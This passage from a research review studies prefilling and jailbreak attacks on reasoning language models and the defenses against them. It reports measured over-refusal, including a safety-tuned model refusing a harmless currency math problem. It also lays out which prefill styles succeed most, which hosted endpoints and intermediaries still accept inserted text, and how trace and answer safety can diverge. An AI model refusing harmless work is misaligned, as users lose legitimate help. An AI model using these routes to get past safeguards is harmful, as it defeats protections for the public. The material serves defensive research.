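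RECAP's code was not yet public, so Zhang and colleagues built their own version for comparison. The table gives safety scores for three models. In the last two columns, each model had to continue from either the first 50 tokens or the full trace of unsafe reasoning that models had generated for WildJailbreak requests.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | First 50 tokens of an unsafe trace | Full unsafe trace |
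|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, ordinary RL | 70.5 | 66.4 | 31.3 | 11.5 |
| R1-7B, RECAP | 74.9 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 14.5 |
| R1-7B, Self-ReSET | 91.3 | 82.4 | 74.8 | 39.7 |
| R1-8B, ordinary RL | 87.8 | 74.2 | 52.8 | 22.0 |
| R1-8B, RECAP | 93.0 | 81.5 | 72.4 | 40.7 |
| R1-8B, Self-ReSET | 94.6 | 87.7 | 82.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL | 82.8 | 62.7 | 56.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, RECAP | 80.2 | 62.5 | 60.4 | 40.6 |
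| Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET | 95.1 | 77.2 | 87.7 | 81.1 |

Self-ReSET scored highest in every comparison, with the largest leads on long unsafe traces. It used half as many passes over the training data as the other two methods. XSTest scores stayed between 96.4 and 98.4, so the gains did not come from refusing everything.

The comparison may understate how well RECAP works. On Qwen3-8B, the rebuilt version handled disguised requests no better than ordinary reinforcement learning did, whereas Peng and colleagues found gains of about ten points on the smaller Qwen3-4B. One difference is that the original RECAP uses a continuous safety score as its reward, while the rebuilt version uses a yes-or-no judgment. When Peng and colleagues tried a yes-or-no reward, R1-8B's WildJailbreak score fell from 88.75 to 82.15.

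The unsafe-trace results are also far below the 98.70 that R1-8B reached in the original RECAP test. Most of that difference probably comes from the test. These traces answered disguised requests, which are harder to recognize as harmful, and the researchers selected traces whose reasoning was already unsafe. Untrained R1-8B also scored lower on them, below 18 at every length, compared with 45.05 in the original test. Training that produces a near-perfect score on one kind of opening can therefore still fail against longer or more persuasive reasoning.

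The clearest example is H-CoT, an attack that gradually works a harmful request into innocent-looking reasoning. None of the models had trained on it. RECAP scored 2.0 on R1-7B and 10.5 on R1-8B (higher is safer), while Self-ReSET, which trains on the model's own mistakes, scored 23.5 and 37.0. That training helped, but the attack still succeeded most of the time.

### Safe answers that follow unsafe reasoning

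RECAP and Self-ReSET base rewards only on the answer and also measure safety mainly by it. This misses harmful details in the reasoning trace, which anyone running an open-weight model can read.

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (September 2026) measured how often the trace and the answer disagree on safety. They count a trace as safe if a classifier finds no harm in it overall, or if at least one sentence recognizes the harm and uses that to refuse, stop or redirect. A sentence that mentions a danger and carries on does not qualify. A response is mismatched if its trace is safe and its answer is unsafe, or the reverse. They call this mismatch "deceptive safety alignment", although their measure does not test whether the model intends to mislead.

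Unsafe openings affected the traces much more than the answers. In Google's Gemma 4 8B, the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell only from 99.36% to 97.44%, but the share of traces with a sentence that recognized and rejected the harm fell from 89.10% to 52.10%. Mismatches rose from 5.75% to 37.38%. In GPT-OSS-20B, they rose only from zero to 1.60%. The paper's text says that mismatches rose in every model, but its figures show a slight fall in R1-14B, from 26.20% to 25.56%. A model with a low mismatch rate can still be unsafe, because a response counts as consistent when its trace and answer are both unsafe.

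The same pattern appeared when Zhou and colleagues applied their version of RECAP training to R1-Qwen3-8B, a later distilled model built on Qwen3-8B. With an unsafe opening, 99.4% of the answers were safe, but 29.1% of the responses were mismatched. At most 0.6% of the answers were unsafe, so at least 28% of the responses must have combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. If the judge also read the attacker's opening, that text may account for some of the harm it found.

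Their method, SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), keeps the unsafe openings but changes the reward for harmful requests to

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{trace}} \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{answer}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{trace}}$ and $R_{\text{answer}}$ are safety ratings from 0 to 1, $N$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the number of sentences before the first one in which the model recognizes and rejects the harm. If the model never does, $k = N$. Suppose the model first does so in the third sentence of a ten-sentence trace, so $k = 2$. If the trace is rated 0.9 and the answer 1, the reward is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.86$. A perfectly safe answer after a trace in which the model never recognizes the harm gets a reward of 0.5.

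The table compares the two rewards on StrongREJECT with an unsafe opening. The middle column gives the percentage of traces with at least one sentence that recognizes and rejects the harm.

| Model and training | Safe answers | Traces that reject the harm | Trace and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen3-8B, RECAP | 99.40 | 57.80 | 70.93 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, SARA | 97.44 | 75.10 | 85.30 |
| R1-14B, RECAP | 99.04 | 70.90 | 80.51 |
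| R1-14B, SARA | 95.85 | 77.00 | 84.66 |

SARA made the traces safer but lowered answer safety by two or three points. That tradeoff may be reasonable for an open-weight model but is a poor one for a hosted service that hides the trace. A simpler reward may avoid it. When the team rewarded only the overall safety of R1-Qwen3-8B's trace, 99.4% of answers were still safe, and trace and answer agreed in 84.4% of responses.

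One of the judges that scored the traces also supplied rewards during training, so the model could have learned to satisfy that judge without reasoning more safely. Two judges not used in training gave nearly the same advantage over RECAP, 15.3 and 18.2 points compared with 17.3. But the openings in this test were produced by the same procedure as those in training and began with the same sentence, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar openings.

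When R1-Qwen3-8B was trained without unsafe openings and rewarded only for its answers, 99.8% of its answers were safe under attack, slightly more than with RECAP's openings. On R1-14B, the openings raised the figure from 92.7% to 99.0%. The attack may have been too weak to show a similar benefit on R1-Qwen3-8B, since 87.9% of that model's answers were already safe before this training. The openings still made its reasoning traces safer.

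Rewarding a model for safe-looking reasoning traces may also teach it to leave out what would reveal a problem. OpenAI had tried to avoid this risk with GPT-OSS, and Zhou and colleagues cite research on it. Their tests measure what the traces contain, so they cannot show whether the traces still reliably record how the model reached its answer.

### Recovering from harm or refusing more often

Because over-refusal can also raise safety scores, Ri and colleagues tested six training methods on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. STAR-1, SafeKey, R1-ACT and ThinkSafe fine-tune a model on example traces that contain safety reasoning. RAPO and STAIR train it to prefer better reasoning over worse.

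The tests used 2,500 disguised harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals. The researchers chose difficult sets because the models already did very well on standard ones. The table gives the results for two of the four models, in percent. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: harmful requests answered | Qwen3-8B: harmless requests refused | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful requests answered | GPT-OSS-20B: harmless requests refused |
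|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9 | 6.0 | 26.5 | 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 71.7 | 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 | 28.0 | 71.0 | 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 | 37.8 | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 | 44.6 | 18.8 | 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 67.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8 | 45.3 | 26.4 | 68.6 |

Across all four models, refusals of harmless requests rose in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and method. In the other three, the model answered more harmful requests, so no combination improved on both measures. STAR-1 and SafeKey use reasoning traces from another model, so some of the damage to GPT-OSS-20B may have come from replacing the safety reasoning that OpenAI had trained into it.

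The methods didn't make the reasoning more decisive either. After training with ThinkSafe or STAIR, which use traces the model wrote itself, the outcome was still about as predictable from the first token, and the traces changed direction less often. STAR-1 and SafeKey made the outcome harder to predict at the start, but the number of changes that affected the answer stayed about the same.

The six methods did not include RECAP or Self-ReSET. The main tests also didn't use prefilling, so they don't show whether any of the six would help a model recover from an unsafe opening. The results are a reason to doubt safety gains reported without a hard test of over-refusal, but they are not direct evidence against recovery training.

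Three other studies tested both STAR-1 and RECAP, which allows a rough comparison. Peng and colleagues found that STAR-1 lowered R1-8B's XSTest score from 90.40 to 78.40, while RECAP raised it slightly to 91.87. Zhang and colleagues found that STAR-1 lowered XSTest scores by 11 to 18 points on three models, while RECAP changed them by less than 3 points in either direction. XSTest is fairly easy, but Zhou and colleagues also used OR-Bench-Hard, which supplied nearly half of the harmless requests in the Princeton tests. On R1-Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 lowered the share of these requests that the model answered from 67.6% to 49.9%. RECAP left it almost unchanged at 67.0%, and SARA raised it to 91.2%.

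These figures suggest that recovery training does not have to make a model refuse more. All three recovery methods reward both helpful answers to harmless requests and safe answers to harmful ones, which probably explains much of the difference from STAR-1. The evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, most of them distilled from R1 and weakly protected to begin with. GPT-OSS-20B would be a harder case, because it had the most safety training of the models in the Princeton tests and lost the most from some of the added training.

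## October 2025 to June 2026: safeguards applied while the model runs

Recovery training changes a model's weights, but a company that hosts a model can instead add safeguards to the software around it. That software can check a response while the model is writing it, insert its own words, or reject prefilled text before it reaches the model.

### Bringing back the model's own judgment

*Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025) describes a safeguard that uses the chat template. Safety training teaches a model to refuse right after the tokens that open its turn. The researchers found that reinserting those tokens partway through a harmful response often makes the model refuse there too.

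In the regenerating version, the software pauses the response at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy. It adds the turn-opening tokens to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the new text contains a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops the response. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original. This version requires no training.

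The probe-based version inserts the same tokens but doesn't let the model write anything. Instead, a logistic regression classifies the response so far as harmful or harmless, using the model's hidden representation at the inserted tokens. The researchers trained this probe on 30,000 conversations, sampled every 25 tokens, and it classified more than 99.5% of the validation examples correctly. Probes applied to the last ordinary token of the response did consistently worse. In a Llama model, as the response grew longer, harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart at the inserted tokens but harder at the ordinary ones.

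To test both versions, the team needed long harmful openings, which well-trained models rarely write. They fine-tuned a GPT model to remove its safety training, collected answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, and prefilled the first part of each answer. The probe-based version stopped nearly 100% of responses at every prefill depth up to 2,500 tokens, in all the open-weight models tested. The regenerating version exceeded 95% on most of the models with strong safety training but did worse on distilled R1. It also helped Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model from Anthropic, which refused less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens without the safeguard, but more than 95% of the time after 500 with it.

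With the 2024 recovery training, the refusal rate fell to about 40% at 500 prefilled tokens, probably because Qi and colleagues had trained with harmful openings of at most 100 tokens. Recovery training did somewhat better on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the model used for the comparison of defenses in the table. The middle column gives the range over four sets of harmful requests.

| Defense | Stopped or refused after 500 prefilled tokens | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged |
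|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| 2024 recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its response was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, regenerating | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe-based | 99.7–100.0% | 0.4% |

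The first two rows count refusals that the model wrote itself, while the other rows count alarms raised by a check. In the first two rows, the model had only 50 tokens to refuse when under attack, so a later recovery counted as a failure. The alarms in the last column would add to the 14% of harmless requests that Gemma already refused on its own. All the harmful openings came from one fine-tuned model, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to subtler text.

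The probe was fast and kept working after further training. Each check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the response's length, because the software reused computations the model had already done. A separate classifier needed nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token response. The probe still caught more than 99% of the attacks after 1,000 steps of ordinary, harmless fine-tuning. In the recovery-trained Gemma, 50 steps of such fine-tuning reduced the refusal rate with 100 prefilled tokens from 90% to 10%, so developers who adapt a recovery-trained model to their own data may undo its protection without noticing.

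Neither version fully protects a hosted service. A few harmful tokens can reach the user before a check stops the response, and the probe works only for an operator who can read the model's internal state.

### Starting the reasoning with a safe phrase

A host can also use prefilling as a defense, by writing a safe opening before the model starts to reason. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tried this with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first". In the zero-shot version, which needs no training, the software puts the phrase after the opening think tag of every request and leaves the thinking block open. The table compares this with an empty thinking block on distilled R1 models. The harmful response rates are averages over two test sets, and all figures are rounded percentages.

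| R1 model | Harmful responses: normal / safe phrase / empty block | AIME 2024 accuracy: normal / safe phrase / empty block |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 45 / 18 / 4 | 47 / 50 / 23 |
| 8B | 37 / 15 / 4 | 53 / 53 / 40 |
| 14B | 33 / 13 / 4 | 70 / 73 / 13 |
| 32B | 26 / 12 / 3 | 63 / 60 / 30 |

The phrase removed more than half of the harmful responses with almost no loss of accuracy in mathematics. An empty block removed far more of them but also lost much of the accuracy, as earlier studies had found. When the researchers put a similar reminder at the end of the reasoning instead of the start, the 7B model's harmful response rate on StrongREJECT was 30 points higher.

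The main version of SafePath fine-tunes the model to begin its reasoning with the phrase when a request is harmful, and doesn't train the rest of the trace. For R1-8B, this took 20 training steps and about a minute and a half. The trained model sometimes repeated the phrase later in its reasoning, although the training examples had it only at the start. Under one persistent jailbreak method, it did so more than eight times per response.

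Jeung and colleagues also trained R1-8B to begin with a blunter phrase, which stated that the request seemed harmful, but the original, gentler phrase worked better overall. With the blunt phrase, harmful responses on one test fell to 2.7%, compared with 7.7% for the original, but accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 84.0% to 47.6%. In one example, the model refused to solve a mathematics problem about converting money.

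Prefilling is hard for this defense to stop because the attacker's words go where the safe phrase would. When the researchers started the reasoning with an agreeable sentence, the trained version of the defense lowered the attack success rate from 26.2% to 18.6% on R1-7B and from 18.1% to 8.6% on R1-8B. It lowered the success rates of several other jailbreaks by much more. Training the same models to refuse outright raised the success rate of prefilling to 32.2% on R1-7B and 25.7% on R1-8B, which fits the 2024 account of shallow safety training. The zero-shot tests did not include a prefilling attack.

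### Correcting the reasoning only when it goes wrong

A fixed phrase affects every request, including harmless ones, and does nothing if the reasoning goes wrong later. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposed SafeThink, which intervenes only when the reasoning appears unsafe. After each reasoning step, Llama Guard 3 gives the trace a safety score from −1 to 1. If the score is below 0, the software discards the step, adds the words "Wait, think safely", and samples three candidate replacements from the model.

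The researchers wanted a phrase that would make the next step safe while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible. If $x$ is the request, $z_{<t}$ the reasoning so far and $s$ the added phrase, they looked for the $s$ that minimizes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_M(\cdot \mid x, z_{<t}, s)\,\big\|\,P_M(\cdot \mid x, z_{<t})\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big[R(z_t) \ge \tau\big] \ge \rho,$$

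where $R(z_t)$ is the safety score of the next step, $\tau$ is the passing score and $\rho$ is the share of sampled steps that must pass. GPT-4 suggested candidates of one to five tokens, and the team compared them on examples of unsafe reasoning. Phrases that only asked the model to think again left the score below the threshold. Phrases that mentioned safety raised it above.

The tests used six open-weight multimodal models, which take images as well as text, and many of the attacks hid the harmful request in an image. GPT-4 judged both the trace and the answer, and an attack counted as successful if any of three responses was harmful. SafeThink lowered the success rate against LlamaV-o1 from 63.33% to 5.74% on one test set, and against R1-Onevision from 69.07% to 5.65% on another. The table gives averages for five of the models, with accuracy measured on MathVista, a test of mathematical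 reasoning about images.

| Defense | Attack success rate | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.01% | 63.51% |
| Empty thinking block | 31.09% | 54.41% |
| SafePath's phrase, zero-shot | 31.75% | 60.86% |
| SafeThink | 5.30% | 63.46% |

SafeThink added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to responses that took about 7 to 9 seconds. The empty block helped much less here than it had with the distilled R1 models. This may be partly due to the image attacks, the rule that one harmful response in three counts as a successful attack, or differences between the models.

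Correcting the first three reasoning steps was usually enough, since the later steps mostly stayed safe when Ghosal and colleagues then switched the monitor off. With the phrase, two sampled steps were enough to find one that met the threshold, but without it even the best of 20 scored below. Under attack, the models could still reason safely but almost never did so unprompted.

The 500 examples used to choose the phrase came from the same four collections as the tests, so results may be somewhat worse on unfamiliar attacks. None of the tests used a prefilled trace. A monitor could react to an attacker's unsafe opening, but if the attacker supplies the whole trace and closes the block, there are no reasoning steps left to correct.

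### Whether a model can tell that someone else wrote its words

These defenses all rely on software to detect a problem. A model that recognized inserted text could reject it without help. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models have this ability, which the paper calls prefill awareness.

The researchers avoided harmful text because a model might reject it for being harmful without noticing that someone had inserted it. Instead, they used 1,527 everyday choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for or against the model's usual choice, as the start of its reasoning, roughly the first 25 words of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. Finally, they asked the model whether it had written everything attributed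 to it.

The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted texts that the model detects and the share of genuine texts that it accepts. Guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eight models, detected 35% of inserted reasoning that went against its preference and never rejected its own text, so it scored about $(35 + 100)/2 \approx 68\%$. Its score on the other two kinds of insertion was as low as 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also scored above chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) detected almost nothing.

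Even the best result partly reflects the test's design. Anthropic's interface didn't allow prefilled reasoning, so the researchers put a visible thinking tag at the start of the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 correctly flagged such text and explained why, it cited unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly the tag. It rarely writes that tag in reply to casual questions.

The scores also depended on the wording of the final question. In one comparison on Claude Opus 4.5, balanced accuracy for inserted reasoning was 72% with the standard question, 86% with a detailed explanation of prefilling, and 96% when the model could reason before answering. Asking the model whether it had written every word, without mentioning an attack, gave lower scores than the standard question. A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 points. It also made the model more likely to abandon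 a position it had written itself. In one condition, the rate rose from 1% to 12%.

Wang and colleagues separately measured resistance, meaning how often a model returned to its usual choice despite the inserted text. Resistance barely correlated with detection (0.08). All eight models, including the four that detected almost nothing, resisted far more when the text went against their preference. When another model rephrased the inserted text, the Claude models detected it much more often but resisted it about as often as before. A model can therefore reject a prefill because the content goes against its preference, so a refusal under attack is poor evidence that the model detected the tampering.

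Models also rarely mention what they notice. In another test, with 14 models and ordinary conversations, some could tell original replies from replaced ones when asked, with a best AUROC of 0.80. When told only to continue, just Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 objected to replaced replies, and they rarely did. Detection also matters to evaluators, because a model that recognizes a prefilled test may behave better in it than it otherwise would.

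### What hosted services allow

Since most models can't detect inserted text reliably, some companies, most clearly Anthropic, no longer let customers insert it. In October 2025, Anthropic still recommended prefilling for controlling the format of an answer, though not when the model was using extended thinking. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models now return an error if the last message in a request is a partial answer. Anthropic says older models that support prefilling continue directly from the supplied text.

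OpenAI had already ruled out prefilling. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer who called the feature useful but explained that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training."

The table combines Anthropic's current rules with what Do and Brůna et al. found at other services earlier in 2026. Those services may have changed their rules since.

| Service | Prefilled answer | Supplied reasoning |
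|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | Error | Error if the customer edits the latest reasoning |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted | No separate field |
| OpenAI | Ignored | No separate field |
| Google, Gemini 3, main endpoint | Not accepted | No separate field |
| Google, Gemini 3, compatibility endpoint | Accepted | No separate field |
| DeepSeek V4 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Amazon Bedrock, tested with DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B | Error | Not reported |
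| Common self-hosting software (Ollama, vLLM, TGI) | Accepted by default | Under the operator's control |

A service with no reasoning field may still accept imitation reasoning inside a prefilled answer, but the model may not continue from it. According to Do, Microsoft's Azure service accepts prefilled answers for GPT-4o. It may still have the model begin a new reply, as OpenAI's own endpoints do.

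Google's two entries cover different endpoints, the addresses to which developers' software sends requests. Its main endpoint for Gemini 3 no longer accepts prefilled answers. Google also runs a compatibility endpoint, which imitates OpenAI's format so that developers can switch services without rewriting their software. Brůna and colleagues found that this endpoint still accepted prefilled answers, and used it for their attacks.

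Intermediaries can create similar gaps. A customer's software sends Claude's earlier reasoning back with each new message, and Claude 5.1 and later models check that nothing before that reasoning has changed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a failed check now returns an error by default, and reasoning from one account does not work in an unrelated one. However, OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, tells its customers that their requests to Claude Fable 5.1 are not subject to this check.

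Anthropic's rules also don't stop a customer from sending a conversation that contains an earlier reply Claude never wrote, as long as the last message comes from the user. The ban on prefilling covers only the last message, and the check runs only when a request includes earlier reasoning. With the standard question, Claude Opus 4.5 detected this kind of insertion least often.

### Whom these safeguards protect

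Anyone who runs the weights locally can leave out any safeguard that is not in the weights. They can turn off Any-Depth Alignment's checks, delete SafePath's phrase from the template, run the model without SafeThink's monitor, and use software that accepts prefilled text. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges this and recommends the method for services whose operator controls the software. Only safeguards trained into the model remain, such as recovery training or the fine-tuned version of SafePath.

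In Do's tests on Amazon Bedrock, all 420 prefilling attempts against Llama 3.1 8B failed because Bedrock rejected the requests before they reached the model. The tests therefore didn't measure how the model itself responds to prefilling, and anyone can download the same weights and run them without Bedrock's restriction.

The safeguards protect the public from attackers who rely on a hosted service because they lack the hardware or skill to run a capable model themselves. They also protect companies that run an open-weight model for their own staff or customers, if those companies turn the safeguards on. Common hosting software accepts prefilled answers by default, so Do recommends rejecting any request whose last message is from the assistant. The server can still support features like Qwen3's off-switch by adding the empty thinking block itself after checking the customer's messages.

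People who run a model on their own computers can also benefit from keeping the safeguards on, because the text that reaches the model may come from someone else. The probe-based version of Any-Depth Alignment, for example, lowered the average success rate of four jailbreak methods against Gemma 2 9B from more than 50% to 2%. Those methods work entirely through the prompt, so an attacker could use them against a local model through a shared document or web page without controlling the software.

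## January and February 2026: tests across open-weight models

Two studies from early 2026 measured how well safety training alone withstands prefilling across dozens of open-weight models. Li and colleagues at Huawei varied the position of the attacker's text, while Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, varied its wording and made many attempts against each model. Both teams tested attacks that close the thinking block and also write the start of the answer, a combination that the 2025 experiments on early closing had left out.

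### The same text in two positions

The Huawei team tested 32 models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 harmful requests from five test sets. Most came from versions of SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT that combine harmful requests with 56 known jailbreak techniques. For each request, a Qwen3 model wrote a short passage agreeing to the task in the style of a reasoning trace. A stronger version of the attack surrounded the passage with fixed sentences of encouragement.

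The researchers put the passage either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's output. The two inputs contained the same words and template markers in a different order. When the passage was in the output, it went inside the open thinking block if thinking was on, or after an empty block, as the start of the answer, if thinking was off. The study made 4.6 million model calls, about the number needed for one response per request in each setting, so its success rates describe single attempts.

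The table shows how many percentage points the passage added to the average attack success rate.

| Position of the passage | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | +5.0 | +2.8 |
| Start of the model's output | +41.4 | +34.6 |

With thinking off, the stronger passage multiplied the average rate by 3.4 when it was in the output, an increase of 41.4 points. This implies a rise from about 17% to about 59%. The largest change was in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, whose rate on one test set rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

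Placing the passage in the user's message was more effective against models with weak safety training. On AdvBench, adding it to the request drew harmful responses 7.9% of the time from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 58.6% of the time from R1-70B, which DeepSeek trained from the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The small average effect of this position therefore depends on most models having been trained to distrust such text from a user.

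The two columns of averages cover partly different models because some models have only one mode. The ten of the 32 models that can work in both modes allow a cleaner comparison. These models were usually somewhat less safe with thinking on when there was no added passage, but usually safer with thinking on when the passage was in the output. GPT-OSS-120B gave no harmful responses on AdvBench when the stronger passage was in its reasoning, but 35.2% of its responses were harmful when the passage began its answer. The published examples include GPT-OSS traces in which the model recovers from the passage by referring to OpenAI's policies.

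Li and colleagues also ranked the models by their worst result across the attack settings. GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B were the safest. Newer models were not reliably safer. Seed-OSS, GLM-4.5-Air and Huawei's own openPangu, all from the second half of 2025, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B from July 2024. Larger models were not reliably safer either. In the Gemma family the larger model was safer, but in several others, including GPT-OSS and Llama, the larger models were more vulnerable.

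*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) compared the two positions using strings that a gradient search had optimized to work on many requests at once. On Llama-3.1-8B, putting the string in the model's output instead of its usual place in the user's message raised the success rate by up to 64 percentage points. A further test showed that part of this gain came from the agreeable sentence that the search targeted, not from position. The Huawei comparison isolates the effect of position better because it used the same words in both places.

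The Huawei team also tried the passage on hosted models. On AdvBench, the success rate rose from 0.77% to 83.85% against Gemini 3 Flash, and from 1.73% to 59.62% against DeepSeek V3.2 through the feature that lets customers begin the answer. The rate for GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.19%, but OpenAI's service ignores prefilled answers, so the result isn't evidence about the model. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 1.92% to 3.46%. This is also hard to interpret, because the researchers' sample code uses one general request format for several companies, and Claude may have started a new reply instead of continuing the passage.

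DeepSeek's text-completion endpoint gave harmful responses to 40.58% of the AdvBench requests with no attack text. The sample code for that endpoint sends the request as bare text for the model to continue, without labeling it as a user's message. The model's refusals seem to depend heavily on the chat template.

### Harm in the trace and harm in the answer

In the Huawei totals, a response counts as unsafe if either its trace or its answer is unsafe. The team also reports traces and answers separately for nine reasoning models. The table shows the average and the results for three of the models, using SORRY-Bench requests and the stronger passage with thinking on. The figures are the percentages of responses with an unsafe trace, an unsafe answer, and at least one of the two.

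| Model | Passage at end of request: trace / answer / either | Passage at start of output: trace / answer / either |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 6.7 / 8.5 / 11.8 | 26.0 / 16.6 / 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.8 / 14.1 / 22.5 | 33.4 / 16.6 / 39.1 |
| Seed-OSS, 36B | 4.6 / 8.3 / 10.4 | 38.8 / 20.1 / 43.8 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, 80B | 2.1 / 4.2 / 5.8 | 4.2 / 7.4 / 10.5 |

Moving the passage into the output raised the average rate of unsafe traces by 19 percentage points and of unsafe answers by 8. With the passage in the output, 15.9% of responses had an unsafe trace but a safe answer (the total minus the answer column), which is about half of all the unsafe responses. Another 6.5% had a safe trace and an unsafe answer, and in about 10% both were unsafe.

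Moving the passage added about 21 points on these nine models for a person running the model locally, who can read the trace, and 8 points for a customer of a service that hides the reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, the rate of unsafe traces doubled while the rate of unsafe answers rose by only 2.5 points, so checking only the answers would have shown almost no effect.

Scoring the trace also widens the average safety gap between thinking on and off. Without any added passage, four hybrid models responded unsafely to an average of 16.31% of SORRY-Bench requests with thinking on and 9.30% with it off. Counting only the answers lowers the thinking-on average to 10.79%, so most of the apparent harm from thinking was in the traces. Thinking still raised the rate of unsafe answers from the three Qwen3 models by 2.7 to 6.3 points, in line with most of the 2025 studies of that family. For GLM-4.5-Air, thinking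 lowered the rate from 14.92% to 9.12%.

The classifier adds some uncertainty. Li and colleagues used Qwen3Guard and noticed that it sometimes flagged traces that merely discussed a harmful request before refusing it. It rated one such response "safe" about 80% of the time, "controversial" 10% and "unsafe" 10%. The team took the majority of nine verdicts, which nearly eliminates errors of this kind. If each verdict independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, five or more of the nine would be wrong in fewer than one in a thousand cases, but voting doesn't help with a trace that the classifier misclassifies most of the time.

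### Varying the wording

Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models with 23 kinds of prefill. Their main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 requests, mostly for general information that takes little reasoning to provide. In reasoning models, they put the prefill at the start of the trace unless they were testing another position.

The prefills included agreement, openings that begin the answer, invented citations, false claims of authority, imitated system messages, other languages, and text with scrambled spelling or punctuation. On average across six recent models, imitated system messages succeeded on 73.7% of requests, invented citations on 67.5%, and openings that begin the answer on 67.3%. Scrambled text did poorly. General agreement succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, but agreement that named the topic of the request succeeded on 47.1%.

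In the 2023 priming attacks on Llama-2, a bare phrase of agreement also worked much less well than an opening that started the answer. Many evaluations still use a stock phrase of agreement as their only prefill, so a model can pass them and remain vulnerable to most other kinds of prefill.

### What 115 tries do to a score

The team's "any attack" score counts a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of 115 attempts works, five for each kind of prefill. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the expected score is

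$$1-(1-p)^{115}.$$

For $p = 0.02$, this is about 90%, so a model that refuses 98 times out of 100 would look almost defenseless. With only five attempts, it would fail on about 10% of requests.

Real attempts are not independent, and some requests and prefills work far better than others. A score of 90% could also come from a model that always complies with nine requests out of ten and never with the tenth. The team's five-try score, which covers only the most effective kind of prefill, helps to distinguish these cases. Qwen3-Next Thinking scored 75.4% on the first measure. A uniform 1.2% chance of success per attempt would produce that figure, but would give a five-try score of only about 6%. The actual score was 32.4%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prefills or requests.

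A few attempts can raise a score substantially. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried three simple prefills on 100 AdvBench requests and counted a request as a success if any of the three worked. Their success rates were 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B, up to 38 points higher than with the usual phrase of agreement alone.

Counting any success is reasonable for an attacker with a local model, who can retry with little effort and easily tell a refusal from an answer, but it is a poor estimate of how a model responds to one attempt. The no-prefill baseline can also be high. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful response to 93.3% of the ClearHarm requests at least once in 115 tries without prefilling. Prefilling raised this only to 98.3%, but it raised the five-try score from 67.0% to 93.3%.

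### Results by family and size

The table shows how often ClearHarm requests succeeded against the main reasoning models. In each cell, the first number is the percentage without a prefill and the second is the percentage with one. The prefill went in the trace or, for GPT-OSS, the analysis channel. The models had the same number of tries in both conditions, and a response counted as harmful only if two judge models both classified it that way. GLM-4.7 comes from Z.ai and Kimi-K2-Thinking from Moonshot AI, both Chinese companies.

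| Model | Any of 115 tries | Best kind, five tries |
|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 76.0 → 96.1 | 46.4 → 91.6 |
| R1-70B | 63.1 → 96.1 | 30.2 → 91.6 |
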